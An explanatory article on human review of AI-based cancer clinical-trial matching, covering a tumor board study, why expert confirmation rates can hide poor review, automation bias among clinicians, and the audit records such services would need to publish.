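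The board's members probably knew which list each trial came from. Fang and colleagues write that the board reviewed the lists together and don't mention hiding the source, though they do describe a blinded clinician in their National Cancer Institute experiment. If the board favored trials that came with the software's explanations, automation bias could have inflated the software's share of the final choices.

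The board rejected 294 of the software's 339 candidates, so it did not always defer to the software. It could still have accepted a few doubtful trials that it would have rejected from a colleague. Or members may have been more suspicious of the software's suggestions, which would make the software's share too low. The clinicians may also have searched less thoroughly because they knew the software was searching too, in which case they could have found more than 17 trials without it.

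A fairer test would merge the two lists, describe every trial in the same format and hide which list it came from. Fang and colleagues declare no competing interests, and the National Institutes of Health supported the work. But the team was testing its own software, and the Chicago staff who led the tumor board evaluation are coauthors.

Of the 294 candidates the board turned down, only 12 were ineligible, and the other 282 were eligible but not recommended. Some treatments were too intensive for a patient in poor health, and others were less suitable than standard care or a more precisely targeted drug. In other cases, the biomarker evidence was weak, or the board's question was about diagnosis rather than treatment. A nurse checking only the written criteria could have correctly approved all 282, leaving patients with a long list of trials that specialists wouldn't advise.

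The overlap between the two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many suitable trials both missed. Wildlife biologists use the same method to estimate the size of a population, catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The clinicians found eight of the software's 45 chosen trials, or about 18%. If their 17 trials were the same share of all suitable trials, there were about 96 in total, and about 42 were on neither list.

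This estimate is very uncertain because it assumes the searches were independent and the board chose well. If both searches tended to find the same obvious trials, the number missed would be higher. If the board accepted some trials out of deference to the software, the number would be lower. Still, a service that checks only what its software found can't make even a rough estimate like this.

Fang and colleagues did not follow patients beyond the board's recommendation, so it is unknown how many of the 54 trials anyone joined.

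### Why the confirmation rate doesn't measure review quality

Reviewers in these programs approved very different shares of what the software sent them.

| Program | Reviewed | Approved | Confirmation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive Bio | 23,912 patient-trial pairs | 17,912 pairs | 75% |
| Tempus, Exigent sites | 33,083 matches | 7,352 patients | About 22% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 24,500 patients | About 4,400 patients | About 18% |
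| Fang and colleagues, Chicago | 339 trial suggestions | 45 suggestions | 13% |

The differences don't show which reviewers were best, because software that filters its suggestions strictly gives reviewers less to reject. Confirmation rates also depend on the question reviewers have to answer. If the Chicago board had approved every eligible trial, its rate would have been 96% instead of 13%, with the same software and patients.

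Even when two services ask the same question, their confirmation rates can hide very different reviews. The rate depends on three things: the share of AI suggestions that are wrong (e), the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers catch (d, the detection rate), and the share of good suggestions that they mistakenly reject (f). The formula is:

Confirmation rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

The first part counts the good suggestions reviewers approve, and the second counts the wrong ones they miss. The table applies the formula to two invented services, each with 1,000 AI suggestions. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real service.

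| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions that are wrong (e) | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong suggestions caught (d) | 100% | 55% |
| Good suggestions rejected (f) | 0% | 5% |
| Good suggestions approved | 750 | 570 |
| Wrong suggestions approved | 0 | 180 |
| **Confirmation rate** | **75%** | **75%** |
| **Confirmed matches that are wrong** | **0%** | **24%** |

Service A and Service B could both truthfully advertise that experts had confirmed 75% of their AI's suggestions. But Service A's reviewers made no mistakes, while at Service B almost a quarter of the confirmed matches are wrong and reviewers also rejected 30 good ones.

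Massive Bio's 75% is compatible with either, because one number can't determine three unknowns, however many patients the study includes. There is no particular reason to think Massive Bio's reviewers resemble those at Service B, but if they did, about 4,300 of the 17,912 confirmed matches would be wrong.

The confirmation rate can also rise while review gets worse. Suppose better software cuts AI errors from 10% of suggestions to 4%, but reviewers come to trust it and catch 50% of its errors instead of 80%. Out of 1,000 suggestions, reviewers missed 20 of the old software's 100 errors. They now miss 20 of the new software's 40, so patients receive as many wrong suggestions as before.

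If the reviewers reject no good suggestions, the confirmation rate rises from 92% to 98%, and a manager could easily mistake the increase for a sign that the service is safer. The better software is still an improvement because it provides 60 more good suggestions. But if the detection rate fell further, to 40%, patients would receive 24 wrong suggestions, which is more than they received with the old software.

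### What cancer staff notice in their colleagues

None of the four programs in the table reports a detection rate, so their records can't show whether reviewers have started to check less. Interviews provide some evidence that this happens elsewhere in cancer care. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 health professionals and one medical AI developer, mostly about tools for imaging and radiotherapy, not trial matching.

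A few participants had seen automation bias in colleagues. One participant said some reviewers tend "to just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment". Other colleagues found it easier to click and move on than to verify the result. Another participant thought younger professionals were more easily influenced.

Participants also described how clinicians can become dependent on the AI: they may start out skeptical and later feel uneasy if it has not also reviewed an exam. Several participants firmly believed that clinicians remain responsible for the final decision, but accepting responsibility in principle evidently doesn't ensure that everyone checks.

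These accounts can't show how common the problem is. Khumalo and Alaqra deliberately chose people familiar with AI, and participants described what they had noticed rather than counting errors. Participants may also have noticed deference more easily in colleagues than in themselves. The temptation to accept an answer without checking it could be stronger in trial matching, because checking one answer can mean searching hundreds of pages.

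To protect clinicians' skills, participants suggested requiring them to do a certain amount of work without AI.

### Records a service would need to publish

To let outsiders judge its human review, a service would need to publish the results of planted-error tests and blinded re-reviews, the changes reviewers made to the AI's suggestions, and patient outcomes.

The service should report the results of planted-error tests separately for each kind of error, because a nurse who always spots a wrong bilirubin value may never notice a missing trial. To test for omissions, the service could remove a good trial from the software's list and see whether the reviewer adds it back. It should also publish the number of tests. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. If they caught 120 of 200, the range would narrow to about 53% to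 67%.

A single round of tests is not enough. One hospital in the interview study had validated a commercial tool before using it, but the tool still produced too many false positives in practice. Fang and colleagues recommend testing the tool locally again after any substantial change to the model, its instructions or the trial list. Reviewers need retesting too, since they may trust the new version more than the old one.

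In a blinded re-review, a second qualified person judges a sample of real cases from the original records, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. This shows how often real errors get through, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. In a sample of 50 confirmed matches from each of the two invented services, the second reviewer should find no errors at Service A and about 12 at Service B, so a fairly small sample could be enough to distinguish them.

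The sample also has to include suggestions that the first reviewer rejected and trials that the software rejected before a reviewer saw them. Otherwise the service would learn nothing about the good options its patients lost. A random sample of the trials the software rejected might contain very few mistakes, so the service should add near misses, which failed on a single criterion. It should report the two groups separately, because the near misses will contain a higher share of errors than the random sample.

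The service should publish anonymous figures for each reviewer on how many suggestions they removed, reordered or added, how long they took, and how often they opened the source records. If cases are assigned at random, reviewers can be expected to make changes at similar rates. Suppose five nurses each remove about 15% of suggestions and a sixth removes 1%. The sixth may be approving too readily, or the other five may be rejecting good trials. The change records show that the reviewers disagree, and a blinded re-review of the same cases could settle which explanation is right.

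Outcome records should follow every suggestion until the patient enrolls or drops out, and give the reason for dropping out. It would count against the review if a trial site rejected a patient for not meeting a criterion when the patient's records had already shown this. A rejection based on a new blood test would not count against it, and neither would a patient's decision to stay closer to home. If Cleveland Clinic had published the reasons for later dropouts among the 4,400 patients who passed nurse screening, readers could have worked out how many of them resulted from poor review.

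Enrollment alone is not a good measure of success, because a service could raise it by steering patients into trials they would do better to avoid. Survival and quality of life matter more, but they are hard to interpret, since patients well enough to join a trial would probably live longer than other patients anyway. Outcomes also can't show whether a patient missed a good trial because nobody suggested it.
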